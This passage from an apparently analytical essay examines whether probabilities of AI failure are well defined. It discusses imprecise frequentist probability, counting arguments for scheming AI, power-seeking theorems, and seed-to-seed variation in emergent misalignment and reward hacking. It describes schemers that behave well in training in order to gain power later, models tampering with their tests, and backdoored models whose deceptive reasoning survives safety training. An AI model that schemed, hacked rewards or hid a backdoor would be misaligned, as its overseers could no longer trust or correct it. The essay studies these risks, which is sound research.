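Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, keep the frequentist definition but drop the requirement that the share must settle. They look at its cluster points, which are the values that the running share comes as close as we like to, again and again, however far along the list we go. The highest cluster point is the upper probability of the attribute, and the lowest is the lower probability. In symbols, with F(n) again the number of failures among the first n deployments:

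upper probability = lim sup F(n)/n

lower probability = lim inf F(n)/n

When every deployment in an odd-numbered generation fails, the upper probability of failure is 2/3 and the lower probability is 1/3. The values in between are also cluster points, because each deployment changes the running share less as the list gets longer, so the share can't skip over them. If the share has a limit, the upper and lower probabilities both equal that limit, which is the ordinary frequentist probability. Every series has an upper and a lower probability for every attribute, so the theory answers Hájek's objection about missing limits.

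The upper probability of success is also 2/3, so the upper probabilities of failure and success add up to 4/3, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 1. The sum exceeds 1 because the share of failures and the share of successes are highest at different times. The lower probability of an attribute is always 1 minus the upper probability of its absence, here 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Fröhlich and colleagues justify using the highest value, rather than, say, the middle of the range, by considering someone who faces the whole series and cares about her average loss in the long run. Suppose an insurer pays a dollar for each failed deployment and charges the same premium for every deployment. At 60 cents, she makes money during safe generations but repeatedly falls behind overall. After generation 21, with about 2.1 million deployments, she has lost about $140,000, and her losses at the end of later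 failing generations are larger still. At 2/3 of a dollar, she is never behind by more than a third of a dollar in total. The upper probability is the lowest premium that prevents her average loss from repeatedly returning to some fixed amount above zero.

Someone on the other side of the contract, who pays a fixed price per deployment and receives a dollar for each failure, would use the lower probability. To get the same protection, she should pay no more than 1/3 of a dollar per deployment.

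Information can narrow the range. Fröhlich and colleagues define the probability of failure given some condition by counting only the members that satisfy the condition. In the example, the limiting failure rate is 5% for deployments in odd-numbered generations and 1% for those in even-numbered generations. A customer who knows which kind of generation she is using gets a single number. She needs the range only if she doesn't know, because the proportions of deployments in odd- and even-numbered generations never settle.

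The width of the range depends on how fast the generations grow. If all deployments in odd-numbered generations fail and each generation is g times as large as the last, the share of failures keeps moving between about 1/(g + 1) and g/(g + 1). Tenfold growth gives a range from about 9% to 91%. If the growth factor increases without limit, the range is 0 to 1. Fröhlich and colleagues use essentially this construction for series with any finite number of possible outcomes. They also prove that, conversely, any upper and lower expectations on a finite set of outcomes that satisfy the usual consistency rules come from the running averages of some series. When the only outcomes are failure and success, the share of failures can therefore have any lower and upper limits from 0 to 1.

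### How common are series without a limit?

We can't determine by mathematics alone how often to expect series without a limit. Under the usual assumption of independent trials with a fixed chance, they have probability 0. But in some topological senses of "most", most series have no limit, and even swing all the way between 0 and 1. Fröhlich and colleagues show that whether most series lack a limit can change with the choice of topology or with how one represents series as real numbers. They conclude that these results imply nothing about the series we will actually encounter.

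Fröhlich and colleagues cite as evidence measurements collected by Gorban, in which frequencies failed to settle even over long periods of observation. They also follow Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky, who expected stable frequencies to break down where people act deliberately. This is plausible for AI systems, since developers repair models after failures and attackers look for new weaknesses after repairs. But no finite record can show that a share will keep swinging for ever. A developer that has watched eight generations alternate between failing and safe doesn't know that the ninth will fail. Fröhlich and colleagues regard an endless series without a limit as an idealisation of frequencies that stay unstable for a long time, just as a series with a limit idealises frequencies that look stable.

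They admit that this leaves the theory with little empirical content so far. A finite part of a series doesn't constrain its upper and lower probabilities, just as it doesn't constrain a limit. To learn about these probabilities from data, we would have to assume something about how the observed part represents the rest, for instance with von Mises's selection rules. They leave this for later work.

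### The range depends on the order too

Fröhlich and colleagues take the series as given, so their theory doesn't remove the need to choose an order. In the doubling example, alternating failures with successes gives a failure rate of exactly 1/2 instead of a range. Reordering can also turn a single limit into a range. If every hundredth deployment fails, we can reorder the deployments so that the running share of failures keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1. The lower probability of failure is then 0 and the upper probability is 1, instead of 1% for both.

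One way to try to be impartial is to admit every order and report the lowest and highest values they give. By the reordering theorem, this range is 0 to 1 for any attribute that infinitely many members have and infinitely many lack, so the approach loses as much information as label independence does. An insurer who wanted protection against every order would have to charge a full dollar per deployment, whether the flaw affected half of the generations or one deployment in a million.

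Admitting fewer orders gives more useful ranges. If we are unsure only about the order of deployments within each day, and the number per day stays below some maximum, the range from 1/3 to 2/3 doesn't change. Reshuffling each day's deployments affects an ever smaller fraction of the running total, so it belongs to Lévy's group of harmless reorderings. If we can't decide whether to list deployments by start date or end date, and the two orders give rates of 1% and 2%, we can report a range from 1% to 2%.

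The reasons for accepting an order have to come from outside the frequencies. The insurer has a reason to count by date, because she pays claims by date and can run out of money on a particular day, so it doesn't matter to her that another order would have given a lower rate. Someone who asks which pocket universe we live in has no such reason, because no payments or decisions arrive in the order that any cutoff sets.

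## Do counting arguments about AI goals have a defined probability?

One well-known argument for expecting dangerous AI systems depends on how many of the possible AI goals are dangerous. But these goals have no dates, so we don't have the reason an insurer has for listing cases in a particular order.

### The counting argument for schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, and calls such a system a schemer. Suppose a model's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in 2050. If it can work out that it is in training and that its developers will change its goals if it misbehaves, giving the answers they want is a good way to protect its goal until it can act freely.

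The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each meant to improve its performance on a few examples. The argument, which Belrose and Pope (2024) quote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, concerns the kind of model that this process produces:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training.
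2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond training and still get high reward, as long as scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. So among the models that get high reward, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 4 follows only if training is equally likely to produce every well-performing model. Carlsmith explains this strict version of the counting argument but relies on a "hazy" one. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid them. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

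Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human-level, and is trained with standard methods. He bases that figure partly on counting, but also considers the path that training takes through the possible models and the pressures in training that might work against schemers.

The word "more" in step 3 is a problem if we put no limit on the size of the model. There are infinitely many goals for a schemer, such as maximising paperclips in 2050, in 2051 and so on. There are also infinitely many harmless goals that earn high reward, such as answering correctly and, among equally good answers, preferring the one closest to 50 words, to 51 words and so on. We can pair the two lists off with nothing left over, so neither has more members. If we merge them into one list, the share of schemers depends on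 how we merge them.

A network of fixed size can have only finitely many goals, so it is meaningful to say that one kind of goal outnumbers another. But we still have to decide what to count, and whether training makes each thing we count equally likely.

### Should networks always memorise?

Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that generalises has to give the right answers to questions it hasn't seen, while one that only memorises its training examples can answer those questions in any way. So there are "more" memorising networks than generalising ones, and by this argument we should expect training to produce a network that memorises.

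They illustrate this with a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that assign one of these sums to each pair has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Requiring correct answers to those problems removes only about 4,300 of the digits, and almost all the remaining functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Yet the network generalised to new problems.

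Larger networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, so the parallel argument also implies that larger networks generalise worse. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse. They conclude that gradient descent is nothing like sampling uniformly at random from the functions that fit the training data.

This is a good argument against step 4 if the things we count are functions, and it also applies to the hazy version. There seemed to be many ways for a network to memorise, and many researchers took that possibility seriously, but they turned out to be wrong.

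In a comment on the post, Carlsmith replied that it wasn't unreasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone had the evidence. He imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems sensible to think he probably went to a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose we learn that last week he chose between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but it isn't clear that we should change our minds about the restaurant.

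Carlsmith also asks what his critics would replace indifference with. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, or you wake up in one of a thousand identical white rooms, it is natural to spread your credence evenly over the people or the rooms.

The white-room example works because there are only a thousand rooms. If there were infinitely many, equal credences would all have to be zero, assuming credences are real numbers. Bob's case is also finite, but the probability depends on what we count. Equal credence in each restaurant gives Chinese food a probability of 1,000/1,101, or about 91%, while equal credence in each cuisine gives it 1/3. The 91% figure seems better if Bob wandered around until he got hungry, and 1/3 seems better if he chose a cuisine before leaving home.

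Carlsmith grants that evidence about Bob's preferences would change the answer. If Bob had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, we should expect him to do so again. So networks' failure to memorise might be evidence that training won't produce schemers either, but only if we can say which properties training selects for and show that schemers lack them.

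### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, raised a different objection in the comments on the post. He wrote that a counting argument has to count programs rather than functions, including all the programs that compute the same function.

Suppose a model's program is exactly 20 bits long. A general rule that fits the training data needs 8 bits, and the other 12 do nothing, like a comment in computer code. Those 12 bits can take any values, so 2^12 = 4,096 of the possible programs implement the rule. A table that stores the training answers needs 15 bits. The remaining 5 bits determine how the model answers new questions, so 2^5 = 32 programs memorise the training answers, and each answers new questions differently.

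| What we count | General rule | Memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 32 |
| Programs | 4,096 | 32 |

Counting functions favours memorising by 32 to 1, while counting programs favours the rule by 128 to 1. In the addition example, each answer takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a table of 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition needs 1,000 bits, counting programs favours it over the table by a factor of more than 2^13,000. The parallel argument therefore fails when we count programs, and its failure doesn't refute a counting argument about schemers that also counts programs.

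Hubinger often uses infinite strings of bits instead of strings of a fixed length. For example, a computer might read its program from an endless tape, where a fair coin toss has set each bit to 0 or 1. The computer stops reading as soon as it has a complete program, and no complete program is the beginning of another. If 101 is a complete program, it runs whenever the tape begins with 101, which has a probability of 1/8. A program of L bits has a probability of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability.

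The probability of a function is then the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that compute it. Some tapes never produce a program that finishes, so the probabilities add up to less than 1, but dividing each by their total corrects this. Ray Solomonoff introduced this way of assigning probabilities in 1964 as a general method of prediction.

Belrose objected to calling this "indifference over infinite bitstrings". She wrote that no probability measure gives every infinite string equal probability, and that the method assumes a strong bias towards short programs. Hubinger answered that the indifference is over individual bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from that.

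Hubinger is right about the strings, because fair coin tosses define a proper, countably additive probability measure on infinite strings. Every string has the same probability, zero. This doesn't conflict with the result about infinite lotteries, because there are too many infinite strings to list. But Belrose is right that this measure doesn't make all programs equally likely. Complete programs are finite, so we can list them, and a 3-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a 13-bit one. The measure doesn't make all functions or goals equally likely either.

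### Does a count of programs favour schemers?

If we count programs, the argument depends on how many bits each kind of model needs. A later commenter on the post described how a schemer might need fewer bits. A program that takes whatever random bits come next as its goal doesn't have to specify that goal, but a program with the goal of being helpful does. If specifying helpfulness takes 30 bits, the program with the random goal is about a billion times as likely, other things being equal.

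Other things may not be equal, because a schemer also needs extra reasoning. It has to work out that good behaviour in training will help it later, and keep checking for opportunities to stop behaving well. If the code for this reasoning takes 35 bits and a schemer's goal is 30 bits shorter than a non-schemer's, schemers are 32 times less likely. If the code takes only 25 bits, they are 32 times more likely. Nobody has measured these lengths for an actual model.

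Carlsmith guesses that the cost of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the saving. He points out that a schemer needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values anyway, if only to pretend convincingly. A non-schemer needs the same concepts, so its only additional cost may be that of connecting one of them to its motivation, and this could be small. (His notion of cost includes the time that the reasoning takes, which a count of bits leaves out.)

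### Any weighting has favourites

Solomonoff's method is one way to give unequal weights to the items in an endless list. Every countably additive distribution over such a list must also weight the items unequally because, as with the lottery tickets, some finite set of them must have at least 99% of the probability.

Suppose the goals on an infinite list get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first seven goals have a combined probability of 1 − 1/128, or about 99.2%, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 0.8%. If the goals that lead to scheming are in the odd-numbered places, the probability of a schemer is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ..., which is 2/3. If we swap the first goal with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the goals that lead to scheming move to the even-numbered places, and the probability becomes 1/3.

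| Places of the goals that lead to scheming | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10, then every second place from 12 | 99.93% |
| Every odd place | 66.7% |
| Every even place | 33.3% |
| 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14 and so on | 30% |
| Every second place from 11 | 0.065% |

We can get any other probability by writing it as a binary fraction. For example, 0.3 in binary is 0.01001100110..., with ones in places 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on. A one in place n is worth 2^-n, which is the weight of the nth goal, so putting the goals we are counting in those places gives them a total probability of 0.3. This is like the theorem that a reordered list can have any limiting frequency, except that here the first few places matter most.

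Giving each goal a fixed weight, however, produces a definite probability for schemers that doesn't depend on the order of the list. The weights are all positive, so they add up to the same total in any order, as long as each goal keeps its own weight. But someone still has to justify the weights, for example by explaining why the paperclip goal gets 1/2 and the helpful goal gets 1/4 rather than the reverse.

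### Changing the programming language

Weighting goals by program length still depends on a choice of language, because the same goal can have a short program in one language and a long one in another. We could design a language in which the single bit 0 means "be helpful", which would give that goal a probability of at least 1/2.

The standard response is the invariance theorem. Suppose A and B are general-purpose languages, and an interpreter for B can be written in A using c bits. Putting this interpreter in front of any B program gives an equivalent A program that is c bits longer, so a function's weight in A is at least 2^−c times its weight in B. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar upper bound. The lengths of the interpreters don't depend on the function, so switching languages can't change any function's weight by more than a constant factor.

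This doesn't help much with AI goals, because the factor can be very large. Even a 20-bit interpreter, which is much shorter than real ones usually are, allows a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Suppose one language gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer, a probability of 99.9%. If a second language multiplies the weight of the non-schemers by 2^20 and leaves the weight of the schemers unchanged, the odds become about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a non-schemer.

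For ordinary prediction, enough data can outweigh the effect of the choice of language. Suppose one hypothesis predicts each new bit with certainty and another gives it a probability of 1/2. Each correct prediction doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, so 20 of them cancel a factor of 2^20 against it in the prior odds. But a schemer behaves well in training, just as a well-meaning model does. If the two give exactly the same answers, training data never changes the odds between them, and they still depend on the choice of language.

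Belrose and Pope make a related complaint about the word "simple". If it means "short in an efficient language", and an efficient language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling schemers simple just means calling them likely.

### Bertrand's chords

Goals with continuous features raise the same difficulty, even without a list. Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in the nineteenth century, and Belrose and Pope mention it as one of the paradoxes of the principle of indifference. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is then drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

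- Choose the two endpoints at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint lies on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The sides of the triangle are half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
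- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The first method spreads probability evenly over the circumference, the second over a radius and the third over an area. We need to know how the chord is drawn to know which answer is right, because "at random" could mean any of the three.

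Critics of counting arguments think "a random goal" is incomplete in the same way. We might describe a possible AI by its goal, behaviour or weights, and assigning equal probability under one description usually doesn't assign equal probability under another. Belrose asks how anyone has established a non-arbitrary measure on "mind-space".

Defenders of counting can answer that Bertrand's three methods disagree much less than the paradox suggests, since they all give probabilities between 1/4 and 1/2. Similarly, friendly goals may be rare under almost every description of the possibilities that doesn't build in detailed information about what humans want. If so, we could be confident that friendly goals are unlikely without knowing which description is right.

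This is the best reply to the paradox, but "almost every description" is itself a count, now of descriptions. In the programming language described earlier, the friendly goal has a probability of at least 1/2. Defenders will reasonably say that this language is contrived, but then they are judging descriptions by how natural they are and no longer by how many there are. Training also builds in detailed information about what humans want, because the examples come from humans. The two sides disagree about whether it builds in enough.

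The critics can also use biology to argue that a process that selects for something can easily reach a tiny part of the space of possibilities. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a tiny share would produce legs. But evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs were useful where those animals evolved.

A second reply is that we can't avoid having a probability. Suppose someone offers you a billion dollars if advanced AI doesn't kill everyone, in exchange for one cent if it does, and the bet could be settled either way. Almost anyone would accept, which implies some credence that people survive. But if you care about the average payoff, that credence only has to be above about one in a hundred billion. You could accept this bet and still refuse both sides of a bet at even odds. Your betting would then fit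 a range between a lower and an upper probability rather than a single number.

### Are goals fundamental?

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which might tell us what to count. For example, if a factory picks the length of a cube's side and that length determines the volume, we should be indifferent about lengths.

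Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think the counting argument depends on something like it. If a model has a separate "slot" for its goal, and what is in the slot explains its behaviour, then we could be indifferent about goals without being indifferent about behaviours. That would save the argument about schemers but not the one about memorising.

They doubt that networks work like this. Machinery that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, so they expect training to favour more specialised networks. They think a trained model has a collection of habits for different situations, which may or may not be useful to describe as a goal.

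Carlsmith answered that people do have goals that explain their behaviour. Someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there and knows the ticket will get her there. If an AI system plans in the same way, its goals also explain its behaviour. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the equal weights. The traveller's goal explains why she bought the ticket, and her upbringing, job and friends explain the goal. In a trained network, the training data and the initial weights explain whatever goals it has. Under Huemer's rule, we would then apply indifference to the earliest of these causes, not to the goals.

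### What "most" means in power-seeking theorems

Some mathematicians have tried to make claims about "most goals" precise. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as money, computing power or staying switched on. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines two such results, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021).

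Turner's approach uses permutations of a finite set of outcomes. Suppose an AI system can let its developers switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose among outcomes B, C and D. A reward function gives each outcome a value, and the system picks the outcome with the highest value. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. A gets the highest value in 6 of these, so switching off is best in those 6 and staying on is best in the other 18.

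The same is true of any other four different values. So if we sort the reward functions into families whose members differ only in which outcome gets which value, staying on is best for three quarters of each family. In Turner's theorems, "most" means a majority within each family. This definition doesn't require a probability distribution over all reward functions, which is an advantage over the informal argument.

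To turn this into a probability, we have to assume that each rearrangement is equally likely. We could be unsure about the values and still get 3/4, as long as our credences stay the same when we swap the outcomes. De Finetti called this condition exchangeability, though he applied it to trials instead of outcomes. But developers don't treat outcomes as exchangeable. If they train a system to accept being switched off, they are trying to give A the highest value, and we can't use the theorem to work out how often they succeed.

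The result also changes if there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose switching off still leads only to A, but staying on can lead to any of infinitely many others. Norton's label independence then implies that we should expect the best outcome to require staying on, because only one outcome is on the other side. But events continue after a system is switched off, so there may be infinitely many outcomes on that side too. A relabelling can then swap the two sides, so neither is more likely to contain the best outcome. There may also be no best outcome, for example if outcome n has value n.

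Thorstad raises five challenges to power-seeking theorems, including Turner's. Turner has also become a critic. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he writes that the alignment field rests partly on confused ideas, and he rejects the prominent counting arguments for deceptive AI. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximising systems. His theorems are about systems that choose the best action for a given reward function, so if a trained network is not such a system, it doesn't matter how many reward functions favour staying on.

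Hubinger still thinks instrumental convergence is meaningful evidence of danger. But he says that here, too, the argument should count algorithms and not functions.

### Does training pick weights at random?

Weights are a better candidate for counting than goals or functions, because they are what training changes. Developers also draw the initial weights at random from a distribution they choose, so assigning probabilities to those weights doesn't require the principle of indifference.

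A tiny network shows the difference between counting weights and counting functions. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the two products and a number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the bias can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Suppose the network is trained to output 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). What will it output for (1, 1), which isn't in the training data?

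Two functions fit the data. One always gives 0, and the other gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we weight the functions equally, each has a probability of 1/2. But 13 of the 27 settings fit the data, and 12 of them always give 0. If we weight those 13 settings equally, the network continues the obvious pattern of 0s with a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. If the bias has to be 0, only four settings fit, and all of them continue the pattern.

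So a network can be biased towards regular patterns even if training only draws weights at random until some fit. This would explain why networks don't memorise, even if gradient descent has no special tendency to avoid it. Hubinger wrote that his counting arguments had always been about a network's settings, not its functions. He would be happy to count actual network weights, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it. Belrose said that she wouldn't call this a counting argument if it used the real distribution of initial weights. She added that the claim that more weight settings correspond to schemers than to well-meaning models would be empirical and possibly false.

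Ordinary training can avoid networks that generalise badly, even when such networks exist. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on their training examples while rewarding them for doing badly on other examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, although many of the bad networks had weights quite close to its own.

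There are two possible explanations. Good networks might take up so much more of the space of weights than bad ones that a random draw would nearly always find a good one. Or the two might take up similar amounts of space, with gradient descent tending to find the good ones. The experiment doesn't show which is right, because Goldstein's team found the bad networks by searching for them, and that doesn't show how much space they take up. A count of weights would be a good guide to what training produces if the first explanation is right, but it would be misleading if the second is, even if somebody could carry it out.

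A commenter on the post also cites some evidence about goals. In a 2023 experiment, a system trained on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the system learned to go for the coin. A vast number of other strategies would also have fitted those few episodes, but the system didn't learn any of them.

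This is encouraging, but a system that plays a simple video game can't scheme. A system that can scheme would behave well in every training episode with nearly any long-term goal, so moving the coin around wouldn't distinguish between those goals.

Hubinger prefers experiments to theory on this question. His team trained language models to misbehave when a certain signal appeared, then gave them ordinary safety training. The safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones, and the large models' written reasoning remained deceptive. He first said that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then agreed that "disprove" was too strong. Another participant objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about deception that a model develops by itself. The objection is fair,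 because the counting argument is about whether training would produce a schemer, and the experiment tests whether one would survive further training.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Their criticism of counting arguments can't justify so low a number by itself, because if a counting argument provides no evidence, we should return to the credence we would have had without it, which could be anything. They also need their claims about what training favours. They say, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that it can escape.

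Carlsmith didn't examine these claims in detail in his reply. He considered a different possibility, that training favours models that behave similarly on training examples and new ones, and doubted that this would rule out schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both cases. But he thinks it is more useful to argue about what training favours than about the principle of indifference. He says he is happy to give counting arguments less attention if there is good evidence that training works against schemers.

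## What do failure rates from training runs and deployments estimate?

One way to find out what training favours is to train the same model many times and count how often something goes wrong. This doesn't require a list of possible goals, because each training run has its own chance of going wrong.

Suppose a developer fixes a recipe, meaning the network, the training data and all the settings of the training method. The seed then determines whatever the recipe leaves to chance, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. There are finitely many seeds, so some definite share of them, say 2%, leads to a model that deceives its testers. A developer who draws a seed at random has a 2% chance of getting such a model. Because this is a share of a finite population, the counting order doesn't matter, and we don't have to imagine anyone training the model for ever. (Large runs may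 not repeat exactly even with the same seed, because many chips can add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. That is one more source of chance, but it doesn't require an endless series either.)

Researchers often use seeds such as 0, 1 and 2 instead of drawing them at random. Nobody knows beforehand which seeds are bad, so this rarely matters unless researchers choose a seed after seeing the results. For example, if teams train ten models each and release only the one with the best test score, the failure rate among released models may differ from the failure rate among seeds.

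### What changes when only the seed changes

In an early study of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. They varied only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

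McCoy and his co-authors then tested the models on sentences where shallow tricks fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across seeds. The ordinary test couldn't distinguish a model that got all of these pairs wrong from one that got most of them right. So a recipe's failure rate is an average over both seeds and inputs, and seeds that perform similarly on one set of inputs can perform very differently on another.

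Some of the spread between runs comes from which questions happen to be on the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT. Error rates on the test questions had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that the standard deviations over the whole distribution the questions came from would be 0.21 and 2.08 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so real differences between the fine-tuned models account for about 7% of the variance between runs for the smaller BERT and about 86% for the larger, and the rest is luck with particular questions.

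These studies started from an already trained model, whereas *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the whole training process with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs of the same size developed similarly. Two of the fifty were outliers, in which error on the training text suddenly jumped and test scores fell. Even ordinary runs often chose different answers to individual questions, with agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

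Both outliers had 410 million weights, the largest size, so the outlier rate is 4% across all runs but 20% at that size. The second figure is more relevant to someone training another model of that size, but it comes from only ten runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 2.5% to 56%. The two bad runs showed a characteristic pattern in their weights long before their scores dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

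A developer usually trains its largest model only once. That run had some chance of going wrong, but one run is nearly useless for estimating that chance. Even if ten runs produced no bad model, the 95% upper bound on the chance would be about 26%.

### Misaligned behaviour from seed to seed

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make its answers broadly hostile. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, its answers to unrelated questions began to express a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

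In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in twelve open models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code with two seeds, and did the same with secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model threatened the traitor with a gun after training on insecure code, but only ended the friendship after training on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein had another model score the answers from 0 to 10, and counted a run as misaligned if insecure code lowered the average score by a statistically significant amount.

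Their results support several different rates:

| What we count | Misaligned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models misaligned with both seeds | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Runs on insecure code | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Models misaligned with at least one seed | 5 of 12 | 42% |

Three models were misaligned with one seed and not the other, so a study with a single seed could have put them in either group. Part of this inconsistency comes from the cut-off. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned when its score fell by 1.02 points, while Llama-3.1-70B didn't count when its score fell by 0.99. Llama's score fell by 2.06 points with the other seed, so the effect was probably present in both runs, even though only one met the criterion.

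*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a steadier result from five seeds per fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than the original, whatever the seed, though the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Most studies can't run many seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests all 104 combinations of eight models and thirteen sets of training data, but with only one seed each. It finds no clear relation between a model's size and its tendency to become misaligned, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The results may differ because the studies used different ranges of models or different tests. But with only one seed per combination, we can't tell how much of the difference between two models is due to size and how much to luck.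 The paper acknowledges that its error estimates leave out variation between training runs.

### From one recipe to the next

Drawing seeds at random justifies conclusions about other seeds for the same recipe, but not about other recipes, because nobody draws recipes at random. A developer designs the next recipe to differ from the last one, often because of what went wrong.

Schreiber and Goldstein show that a small change, such as stopping fine-tuning earlier, can affect whether a model becomes misaligned. They saved copies of their models during fine-tuning, which took about 40 steps. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task with either seed and wasn't yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. But they chose each stopping point after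 seeing where misalignment began, so a developer who has to choose one in advance might do less well.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that varying the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task produced no clear improvement in alignment among runs that had learned the task equally well.

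Researchers have also repeated training runs to study reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a model learning to program might tamper with the tests that check its code. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs with 33 recipes and reports the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. This step varied between runs of the same recipe, and it also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each problem. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach this threshold than one that had hardly hacked.

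Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that learns from a few runs how each batch of attempts changes the model's later behaviour. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict the median step under eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five actual runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because five runs are a small sample.

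So information about one recipe can help us estimate another's failure rate if we know how the rate depends on what changes between them. The simulator's case was easy in some respects, because the old and new recipes used the same pool of programming problems. A developer who changes the data, size and training method together has no such simulator, and can't assume that the next model will resemble the last few, as the example of the alternating generations showed.

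### Ordinary and hostile uses

Once a developer releases a model, its failure rate also depends on what people do with it. Suppose an ordinary use fails with a chance of 0.1% and a hostile use, in which someone is trying to make the model misbehave, fails with a chance of 10%. If a share h of the uses is hostile, the overall chance of failure is

0.001 × (1 − h) + 0.1 × h

| Hostile share of uses | Overall failure rate |
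|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.199% |
| 2% | 0.298% |
| 10% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 5.05% |
| 100% | 10% |

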